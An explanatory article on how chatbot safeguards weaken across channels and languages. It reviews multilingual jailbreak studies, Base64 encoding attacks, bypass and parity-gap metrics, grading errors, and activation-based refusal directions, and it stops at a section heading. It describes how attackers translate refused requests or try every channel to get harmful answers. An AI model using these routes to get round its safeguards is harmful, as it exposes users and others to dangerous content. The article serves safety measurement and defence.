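# Fallback and accessibility channels as weak points in AI safeguards

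## Safeguards, channels and why protection can differ between them

A chatbot is a program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on a large body of text to respond to the text it receives. Companies that offer chatbots to the public add safeguards, meaning anything that helps stop the model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or a script for defrauding pensioners. A channel is any route by which a request reaches a model or an answer leaves it. People can reach the same model through many channels. They might type in English or Yoruba, speak into a phone, upload a file, use the company's own app, or write software that calls the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use it.

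Many channels exist to make a service accessible or to keep it running. Speech helps people who cannot easily type, support for more languages helps people who do not read English, and a fallback model takes over when the first model is unavailable or a safeguard stops it from answering. But developers have designed and tested safeguards mostly for typed English, and a safeguard that works well for typed English may work badly, or not run at all, in another channel.

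### One request and the layers it passes

Developers seldom rely on a single safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry association of AI developers, describes how its members layer several kinds. Suppose someone opens a chatbot's app and types a request, in English, for letters to trick strangers into sending money.

Before the model receives a request, the developer can restrict who may send one through identity checks, tiers of access and geographic limits. These controls work best where each person has an account with the developer. If another firm's app forwards requests from thousands of customers through one API account, the developer knows the firm but may not know who typed each request.

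The company's app then adds a system prompt before the request. These standing instructions, which the user does not normally see, can include safety rules. A program that calls the API directly has only the system prompt its developer wrote, if any.

A content filter, a separate program that blocks requests it classifies as harmful, may check the request next. If the filter is a language model, researchers call it a guard model. A probe is a small classifier that needs less computing and looks for patterns associated with harmful requests in the numbers the main model computes while processing text. In the system card (a published safety report) for its July 2026 model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes using both against misuse in hacking. A probe screens all traffic, and only what it flags goes on to a trained language-model classifier. This saves computing, but it makes the stronger check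 depend on the weaker one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes can generalise poorly to unfamiliar examples. If a probe misses a harmful request in some language or format, the classifier never receives it. Some services also let requests through when the filter cannot run, which engineers call failing open.

Once the request is past the filter, protection depends on the model's own safety training. Developers show the model examples of requests to decline and harmless ones to answer, then adjust it with reward signals from human raters or other AI systems. This training does not remove the model's ability to write a persuasive fraudulent letter. The Frontier Model Forum says that current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place. A refusal is a learned response to certain kinds of input, so it may not appear when the same request arrives in a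 form the training did not cover.

If the model does begin to write the letters, another filter can check the answer as it comes out and cut it off. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also lists milder steps, such as adding instructions mid-conversation to steer the reply. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests on certain topics. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguard sometimes caught harmless requests. When it happens, the user has changed channel without choosing to, and their protection from a bad answer now depends on the fallback model's training.

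Monitoring continues after the conversation. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal patterns that no single message shows. Its staff can warn or ban the user. But reviewers can only act on what they can read, and some checks cover only some channels. For example, Anthropic described its matching of uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material as a feature of its own products.

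### Why ability outruns safety training

The leading explanation for these gaps comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, a study of jailbreaks, which are requests reworded or reformatted to get past a model's safety training. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns from an enormous and varied collection of text and picks up languages, file formats and notations that nobody set out to teach. Its later training to follow instructions carries over to many of these. Safety training uses a much narrower set of examples, so on some inputs the model can follow instructions but has had no practice in refusing. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalisation. The paper also proposes a second cause, competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. That can happen in any channel, so it explains less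 about the differences between them.

Their sharpest example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters, which hardly anyone uses for conversation. They put 32 harmful requests to several models and labelled the replies by hand. In plain English, OpenAI's GPT-4 and its smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo each gave a harmful answer to about 3% of them. With both request and answer in Base64, GPT-4 did so for 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not work with the encoding. The more capable model had acquired a new channel, and its safety training had not fully followed. (The sample is small. With only the request in Base64, GPT-4's rate was 9%, which is three requests out of 32 against one in plain English.)

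A low failure rate in an unusual channel can therefore mean that the model is safe there or merely that it is incompetent there, and that incompetence lessens as models improve. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models might make the mismatch worse unless developers extended safety training to match.

The argument applies to filters too. A filter cannot flag an input it cannot decode, so Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they guard, which they called safety-capability parity. But cost is a reason to use simpler filters. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models work on) while limiting the computing they use, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that smaller monitoring models cost less but may be less accurate.

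This account was proposed as a hypothesis and remains one. The researchers who proposed it could not inspect the training of the commercial models they tested, so they could confirm it only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for the failures "insufficiently understood". Later experiments mostly fit it. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues treat the failure of safety to carry over between semantically equivalent inputs as a key mechanism, and they found new such weaknesses in translated requests, sets of images and longer conversations. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026), Long, Peng and colleagues report that safety training often fails on linguistic formats it did not include.

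*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model to be less toxic or less biased in one language can carry over well to others, while training it to refuse does not. If a shortage of examples in the other languages were the whole problem, one would expect neither to carry over well.

### A field that works mostly in English

Whether developers extend safety training to a language depends partly on whether anyone studies safety in that language. Yong and colleagues searched for the words "safe" and "safety" in abstracts from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, discarded 28% as off-topic, and recorded by hand which languages the rest studied. The yearly counts were 6, 8, 11, 26 and 118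 for papers on English alone, and 1, 3, 2, 8 and 35 for papers that covered any other language.

The review describes this gap as widening, and in absolute terms it did, from 5 papers a year to 83. But once there were enough papers for a meaningful percentage, the English-only share barely changed, from 76% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, because research on other languages grew at about the same rate.

Those totals still overstate how much any single language has been studied. Chinese, the second most studied, appeared about a tenth as often as English, and mostly in papers that compared many languages. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language studied, whereas every paper on other languages did. Readers can easily mistake a result about English in such a paper for a result about the model.

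Counts of papers are an indirect guide to protection, because the review left out machine-learning conferences and companies do safety work that they never publish at scholarly meetings. But the companies' own reports showed a similar gap. Among 24 top-ranking models that came with a system report, Yong and colleagues found 20 with wide support for many languages and only 5 whose developers reported multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. In a newer review drawing on 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues concluded that the gap in protection persists. They attribute it to uneven pretraining as well as scarce safety data in the languages themselves, so weak ability seems to play some part alongside weak safety training. As an example of current practice at a large developer, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful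 requests in English and six other languages: Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

### Two harms from one weak channel

A weak channel can do damage in two situations, which *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls unintentional and intentional. In the first, someone writing in their own language meets unsafe content without trying to get round safeguards. In the second, someone picks a language because protection is weak there. These people face different risks on the same service, and an average across users conceals both.

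In a hypothetical example, people can reach a chatbot through a website, by phone or by text message. A failure is an unsafe answer to a harmful request, and harmful requests are divided among the three channels in the same proportions as other requests.

| Channel | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Phone line | 8% | 5% | 40 |
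| Text-message line | 2% | 20% | 40 |
| Whole service | 100% | 1.7% | 170 |

The company can truthfully report an average failure rate of 1.7%. But an attacker has no reason to spread requests over the channels in those proportions and can send them all by text message, where the failure rate is 20%, nearly twelve times the average. People who depend on the text-message line, perhaps because they have no internet connection, cannot switch to the website, where the failure rate is one-twentieth as high.

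An attacker who tries every channel in turn may do better still. If failures in the three channels were independent, at least one attempt would succeed for about 25% of requests. Deng and colleagues measured this effect across languages. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 5.96% of their harmful requests on average across nine languages other than English. For 27.30% of the requests, at least one of the languages produced an unsafe answer. The model is long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any system with several unevenly protected channels.

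Aiming for a better average also puts effort in the wrong place. If the company halves the website's failure rate to 0.5%, its average falls to 1.25%. If it instead cuts the text-message line's rate from 20% to 1%, the average falls only to 1.32%. A team whose target is the average should therefore work on the website, which leaves the text-message line's failure rate at 20% for both the attacker and the people who rely on it. Published scores that Yong and colleagues reanalysed show a similar pattern. Over ten languages, ChatGPT had a better average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2, 85.56 against 82.17, but a worse score in its weakest language, 62.6 against 70.1.

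Unlike attackers, most people who depend on a channel do not want an unsafe answer, and they may fail to recognise one. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which a model answering in Hausa, a West African language, presented toxic local products as safe for humans. Account bans might eventually stop an attacker, but they do not help someone who received that reply to an innocent question.

### Measuring the parity gap

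The parity gap is the difference in failure rate between a channel and the main channel on matched requests, which means the same set of requests in each channel's own form. Matching matters because people use channels for different purposes, and a comparison of raw traffic would confuse the safeguards with the users. In the example above, the gap on harmful requests is 4 percentage points for the phone line and 19 for the text-message line. A ratio alone can mislead: 0.02% is also 20 times 0.001%, yet it amounts to about two extra failures in 10,000 requests. (The parity gap compares channels with each other. The safety-capability parity of Wei and colleagues compares a safeguard with the model behind it.)

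The measure needs separate failure rates for harmful and harmless requests. For harmless requests, the failure is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model should have answered. Without this second figure, the easiest way to close the gap in the example would be to make the text-message line decline everything. Its failure rate on harmful requests would drop to zero, the service's average would drop to 1.3%, and the highest rate an attacker could find on any channel would be 5%, but people who rely on text messages would lose the chatbot. Milder versions of this problem are common. According to the Frontier Model Forum, filters that catch more harm often turn away more harmless questions as well.

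Anthropic published harmless-response and over-refusal rates for Claude Opus 5 on two channels. Through the API with no system prompt, 96.34% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, against 98.54% on claude.ai, the company's consumer service. Over-refusal was 0.09% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. If claude.ai counts as the main channel, the API has a parity gap of 2.2 points on harmful requests and minus 0.38 points on harmless ones, so the API gave harmful responses more often and refused harmless requests less often. The comparison is imperfect because the model always used extended reasoning on claude.ai, while the API figures mix results with and without it, and because the tests left out the probes and monitoring that the company uses in production. The gap also varies by type of test. In long simulated conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout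 in 86% of cases on the API and 99% on claude.ai.

Reducing harm does not always require more refusals. Harm and refusals can get worse together. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of 12 Indian languages in which requests in a rigid data format drew more refusals without preventing jailbreaks. Both can also improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while declining fewer harmless ones.

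## How much protection is lost outside English

Three studies tested language models with harmful requests in English and other languages, and got different results for how much protection is lost outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in nine other languages than in English. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) found that between 22% and 44% of the safe answers models gave in English became unsafe when the requests were translated into less-supported languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that more than a third of the model configurations tested were least safe in English.

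Migone very probably works for Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual AI training data and stands to gain if developers decide they need more data in more languages. Welo Data (2025) announced a study in November 2025 and named its data scientist David Harper as lead author. The white paper has the same main title as Migone's paper, and both cover ten models and 79 languages. A Welo Data (2026) press document for the conference Web Summit Qatar carries Migone's name and presents the company's findings. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes how the company chose and graded its prompts, and the table is based on the assumption that Migone used the same ones.

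| | Vij and colleagues | Migone | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English and nine others, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu | English and 78 less-supported languages | English and nine others, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten widely deployed models | 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek |
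| Prompts | Up to 699 per language, from three public sets | About 270 per language, from existing sets | 315 per language, from the MultiJail set |
| Judge | A language model, overruled by human annotators where they disagreed | An automated grader, which the company checked against experts | GPT-5.2, which people checked on 300 responses |
| Main result | On average 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's | Mean bypass rates from 21.9% to 44.4% | Failure rates from 2.3% to 28.1%, with English the worst language for 22 configurations |

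### Acceptable answers and bypass rates

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union ran the joint test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine and partly by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, along with some harmless requests. A response counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant.

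Acceptability in every other language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The two models' averages were 11 points apart, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

Both models were weakest against jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about 50% of responses to these were acceptable for at least one model. Japanese and Korean have plenty of online text, so scarce training data is not an obvious explanation. But unlike the plain harmful requests in the other categories, these prompts tried to make the model override earlier instructions, for instance by revealing a password. The testers put the instructions and the attack in a single message, which made it less clear which the model should obey.

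The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, cites the joint test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and acknowledges that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in less-supported languages and in prompts that mix languages.

Migone measured the bypass rate, which is the share of harmful prompts handled safely in English that get unsafe answers in translation. Suppose a model handles 90 of 100 harmful prompts safely in English, but gives unsafe answers to 30 of those 90 when they are translated. The bypass rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%. The rate excludes the ten prompts that failed in English because the safeguard had already failed without translation.

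The bypass rate helps predict what an attacker gains by translating a request the model has refused, but it differs from the parity gap. If the ten prompts that failed in English also fail in translation, the failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, a gap of 30 points; if all ten get safe answers in translation, the gap is 20 points. The bypass rate is 33% in both cases because it excludes prompts that do better in translation. It can never be smaller than the parity gap and is usually larger.

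The bypass rate can be large even when the parity gap is zero. If a model gives unsafe answers to one harmful prompt in five, at random, in every language, it has no parity gap. But a fifth of the prompts it handled safely in English will fail in translation, so a test that asks each question once will find a bypass rate of 20%. Real models are more consistent than this, but not perfectly so. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 18–28% of prompts switched between safe and unsafe answers when only the random seed or sampling settings changed. In the joint test, Canada's annotators found that a response was as likely to be acceptable in English and unacceptable in Cantonese as the other way round. A bypass rate would count the cases where the Cantonese response was worse and ignore the equal number where it was better.

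Welo Data reported that in the worst-affected models, the share of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the less-supported languages than in English. In other models the gap was about 15 points, 6 to 9 points, or less than 6. The models with a gap of less than 6 points gave many unsafe answers in every language, including English, so the small gap was not a good sign. If Migone analysed the same responses, even a model with almost no gap had a bypass rate above 20%.

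### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

A failure rate cannot show why a model failed. It might be weaker in Swahili than other models are, Swahili might be difficult for all of them, or one prompt might change its meaning in translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together from who answered what correctly. In their version the pupil is a model configuration, the question is a harmful prompt, and a safe response is the correct answer:

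P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are these:

| Term | What it measures | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safely the configuration behaves in general, with English as the baseline | Configuration |
| δ (delta) | How much more or less safely it behaves in this language than in English | Configuration and language |
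| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language is for all configurations | Language |
| τ (tau) | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond the language's general effect | Prompt and language |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented case where α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.4 and τ is 0.8 in Swahili, the bracket shrinks to 0.5 and the chance falls to 62%. Without the prompt-specific term τ, it would be 79%, so most of the loss in this case comes from the particular prompt and could be repaired without retraining the model on Swahili as a whole.

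Different terms can explain the same result. If every prompt fails more often in Swahili, the cause could be one large γ or hundreds of separate τ values. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also set up the model to shrink the other τ values towards zero unless the data supported them. But in a simulation where half the prompts had a real gap, all in the same direction, 60% of the anchors chosen this way had a gap, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. In a simulation closer to their own data, the figure was 27%.

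Even after accounting for the general effects, 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to answer safely than in English, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The gaps were larger for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about discrimination. Less-supported languages also had more prompts that a model answered safely only some of the time, so an attacker using one of these languages might only need to repeat the request.

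### Models that are weakest in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five Claude configurations. The comparison uses raw failure rates, so it does not depend on the choice of anchors. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. In the Grok versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed the expected pattern and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

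The count of 22 makes the result look broader than it is because it counts configurations, and most of the 16 models appear in four of them, each with a different setting for the randomness of word choice. With one configuration per model, English was the weakest language for six of the 16, four of them versions of Grok. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, so a few prompts could determine which language was weakest.

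Despite the reversal, Grok's 12.3% failure rate in Bengali was higher than the overall rate of every GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek configuration in the study.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with XSafety, another set of prompts, and again found English weakest in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that the first result was not a quirk of one prompt set. But eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the 22, and eight GPT configurations had replaced them. They ran the second test only once per prompt, compared with ten times for the first. So English is the weakest language for some models, but which ones seems to depend on the prompts.

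Other researchers using MultiJail prompts got the opposite result. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that English had the lowest rate of harmful responses for every model tested. Only DeepSeek's model exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Zhang and colleagues had found that DeepSeek failed about 3% of the time overall, and that English was its worst language. They used GPT-5.2 to label nearly all their responses, whereas people labelled all the responses in the other study. The two studies may also have tested different versions of DeepSeek's model.

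None of this shows how the strongest current models behave. The joint test used two open-weight models (models anyone can download) from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues mostly tested the smaller, cheaper models that companies sell alongside their best ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores in English with scores on a sample of four languages, one of which is English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full sample than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest drop was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because a quarter of the full sample is in English, the drop in the other three languages must be about a third larger. A perfect score in four languages is good evidence about those languages but little evidence about the 78 less-supported languages in Migone's study.

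Open-weight models seem to fare worse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus.

### Translation errors

The choice of models cannot explain all the disagreement, because studies also disagree about the same model. At least three of them tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that it gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 (9.3%) to the 375 versions of those prompts in five other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that it refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*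 (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) found harmful responses to 34% of prompts in English and only 11% in Yoruba. The studies therefore disagree about how well the model is protected in English, and about whether it is more or less protected in Yoruba.

Bad translations can exaggerate the loss of protection outside English. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable faults in 11%. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it. When a model answers the harmless version, that can look like a safety failure specific to the language. But such errors mostly affected the extreme cases, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap τ across all the prompts. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average unsafe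 rate was about the same with machine translation (11.15%) as with human translation (10.19%).

A comparison of two models in *Scaling Multilingual Safety* is also evidence against faulty translation as the main cause. On the same translated prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer harmful requests than in English, while the other model still refused most of them but also refused more harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages. Faulty translations would probably have shifted both models in a similar direction. People using the second model in another language lose help with harmless requests, which the headline figures of the three large studies would not show.

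Translation is a more serious problem in Migone's study, which used machine translation for 78 languages. All ten models tended to do worst in the same language families, but those families also tended to have more degenerate translations, so the ranking of families may partly reflect the translation software. Differences between models are more reliable, since every model received the same text and the differences remained under all of Migone's controls.

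A correctly translated prompt can still fail to test the intended harm. One prompt in the joint test, about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", was meant as a copyright violation, but the Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. Some researchers therefore rewrite prompts with local names and circumstances, but this does not consistently raise or lower failure rates. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, culturally adapted prompts exposed more failures than directly translated ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, localised prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against five of seven leading models on one prompt set, but more often against the open-weight model Apertus-8B.

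### Poor comprehension mistaken for safety

A model can also seem safe because it does not understand the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when requests were encoded in Base64. Anyanwu and colleagues designed their study to detect this. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts in English, many of them about Nigerian politics and ethnic relations. One native speaker corrected machine translations of the prompts into Yoruba, and another translated them by hand into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language then scored a 30% sample of the responses from six models. They judged separately whether each response was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

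Each cell gives the percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order:

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
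| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 1% of the prompts in Yoruba, the lowest rate in the table, but it understood only 8% of them and refused 1%. In Pidgin, where it understood 87%, it gave harmful answers to 28%, more than twice its rate in English. Its apparent safety in Yoruba might well disappear if a later version understood the language as well as this one understands Pidgin.

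GPT-4o Mini understood enough Yoruba to comply with prompts, but its refusal rate in that language fell from 47% to 1%, and harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood over 90% of prompts in all three languages and still refused more than half, so this loss of protection is not inevitable.

The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% on plain English prompts, though it surely understands more than that. It refused 47% of them, and a curt refusal may have given the annotators no evidence either way. For Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, more responses were harmful (11%) than showed understanding (8%), possibly because the model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, which might well count as harmful when the prompt contains hate speech. Neither problem could account for Qwen3 32B's fall from 99% to 8%.

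Poor comprehension probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B looked safer in Yoruba than in English, but it does not explain Grok's results. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check Grok's responses for signs of misunderstanding and found them in 2.2%. After they corrected for this, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any of the less-supported languages. Grok was the only model family in which they saw signs of a comprehension problem. For comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini misunderstood 0.32% of prompts in Javanese and none in the other languages.

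The same meaningless reply can also affect two studies in opposite ways. In the joint test a response had to be relevant to be acceptable, so gibberish could lower a language's score, unless the annotators set it aside as not applicable. Welo Data's grader had only two labels, safe and unsafe, and gibberish is rarely unsafe. If a model responds to half the harmful prompts in some language with nonsense, the first method may find a large loss of protection and the second may find hardly any. *TukaBench* avoids the problem by counting deflected answers separately, and found that a switch from English to African languages mainly increased deflection, while successful attacks rose for some models and stayed level or fell for others. (In speech, the *RedVox* benchmark has a similar category, "safe by accident".)

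### Judges that miss harmful answers

Most multilingual studies use a language model to grade responses, since few teams can hire annotators in dozens of languages. This is risky. In the joint test, human annotators disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The disagreement rate for Japanese is larger than the difference in acceptability between English and any other language.

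Most often, the judge erred by accepting a harmful answer because it began with a warning. A study that relies on such a judge will tend to report too little harm. It will also tend to understate the gap between English and other languages if models add these empty warnings more often in the other languages. Annotators saw such warnings in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili, but also in English.

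Automated evaluators can also overstate the loss of protection. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusal rates in ten African languages with two of them. A standard evaluator found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the languages. An evaluator built for the study found more, perhaps partly because it could process longer responses without cutting them off. Some of the gap found with the standard evaluator may therefore be measurement error.

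Zhang and colleagues had better results with GPT-5.2 as judge, which agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 responses. However, both evaluators were among the paper's authors, and they had native speakers' help only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages they used Google Translate. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, the measured failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o Mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for the least safe Grok configuration. The three models checked this way stayed in the same order. But a 3-point shift is larger than the whole range of the GPT configurations (4.2% to 6.6%), so comparisons within that family mean little unless the judge is the same.

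### Rankings that change with the metric

Even with perfect translations and judges, it would be hard to say which model protects other languages best. Migone calculated bypass rates from the same responses in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity but each accounting differently for safety in English. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

The choice of prompts can change which model looks better, as an invented example shows. Model A handles 90 of 100 prompts safely in English, and 30 of those fail in translation, a bypass rate of 33%. Model B handles 60 safely in English, and 21 of those fail, a rate of 35%, so A looks slightly better. But B's 60 are likely to be the easier prompts. Suppose both models handled the same 55 prompts safely in English, and 20 of these fail in translation for A and 18 for B. The rates on these shared prompts are 36% for A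 and 33% for B, so B now looks better. Both calculations are legitimate. The first describes what an attacker would encounter with each model, while the second compares more fairly how well safe behaviour carries over into translation.

A buyer choosing a model for a service in Hausa or Khmer should give little weight to a difference of a few places in a ranking. It would be more useful to know how often the model fails in that language, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how well it understands the language.

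### What ordinary questions get in Persian

The tests so far mostly used requests written to be harmful. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, instead used questions that people might ask about the news. During the 2026 Iran war, it put eight prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian and collected 800 responses. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the press release for the study, reports that all four chatbots did worse in Persian.

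One prompt in ADL's *Lost in Translation* asked whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a derogatory term in everyday Persian. The report found that a chatbot identified the word as an antisemitic slur when asked in English. When asked in Persian, it discussed geopolitical strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The chatbot evidently had the relevant knowledge but usually did not use it in Persian, the language the slur comes from.

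Some differences between the English and Persian responses were unrelated to antisemitism. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports ADL's finding that ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English responses and none in Persian. In English, Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties, while in Persian it described what a future conflict would probably involve.

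The study used only eight prompts, too few to estimate a parity gap for Persian in general. ADL also decided what counted as a good answer, including on political questions such as whether Iran spreads antisemitism, and other assessors might have graded some responses differently. The missing links and the description of the war as hypothetical are less open to dispute.

Refusal rates and bypass rates would not capture most of this, because a polite, vague and out-of-date answer is neither a refusal nor harmful instructions. The joint test's annotators noticed something similar in Persian. When the models declined a request, they usually explained why or suggested a lawful alternative, but the explanations and suggestions were better in English.

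## Why refusals fail in less-supported languages, and attempts to repair them

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but helps with it in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm in the Khmer request, or it may have detected the harm but still not refused. The user sees the same answer either way, but in the first case the model needs to learn more Khmer, while in the second it may need only a small adjustment.

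In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that many failures need only adjustment to repair. They tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages, which they sorted by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-supported languages and 43.9% in the six least-supported (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

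### Reading the numbers inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them.

Aziz and colleagues gave the models harmful and harmless requests in the ten best-supported languages and recorded the activations at one middle layer. They averaged the two groups separately and subtracted one average from the other:

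direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

score of a request = its activations · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the request's position along the direction. Many researchers call the direction a refusal direction, because adding it to a model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse. Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction, because harmful requests score higher on it than harmless ones.

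They then used the direction to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These included some languages in which the models seldom refused, so information about harm was usually present in the activations.

But scores in the less-supported languages were lower. Suppose a model tends to refuse requests that score above 5. In English, harmful requests average 6 and harmless ones 2. If the averages in Khmer are 4 and 1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but few harmful requests score above 5. Consistent with this, adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and a larger addition was needed in the less-supported languages.

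The choice of prompts weakens the evidence that the models recognise harm. The harmful requests came from collections of attack prompts and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets also differ in subject and tone, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. A harder test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

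### Strengthening the signal

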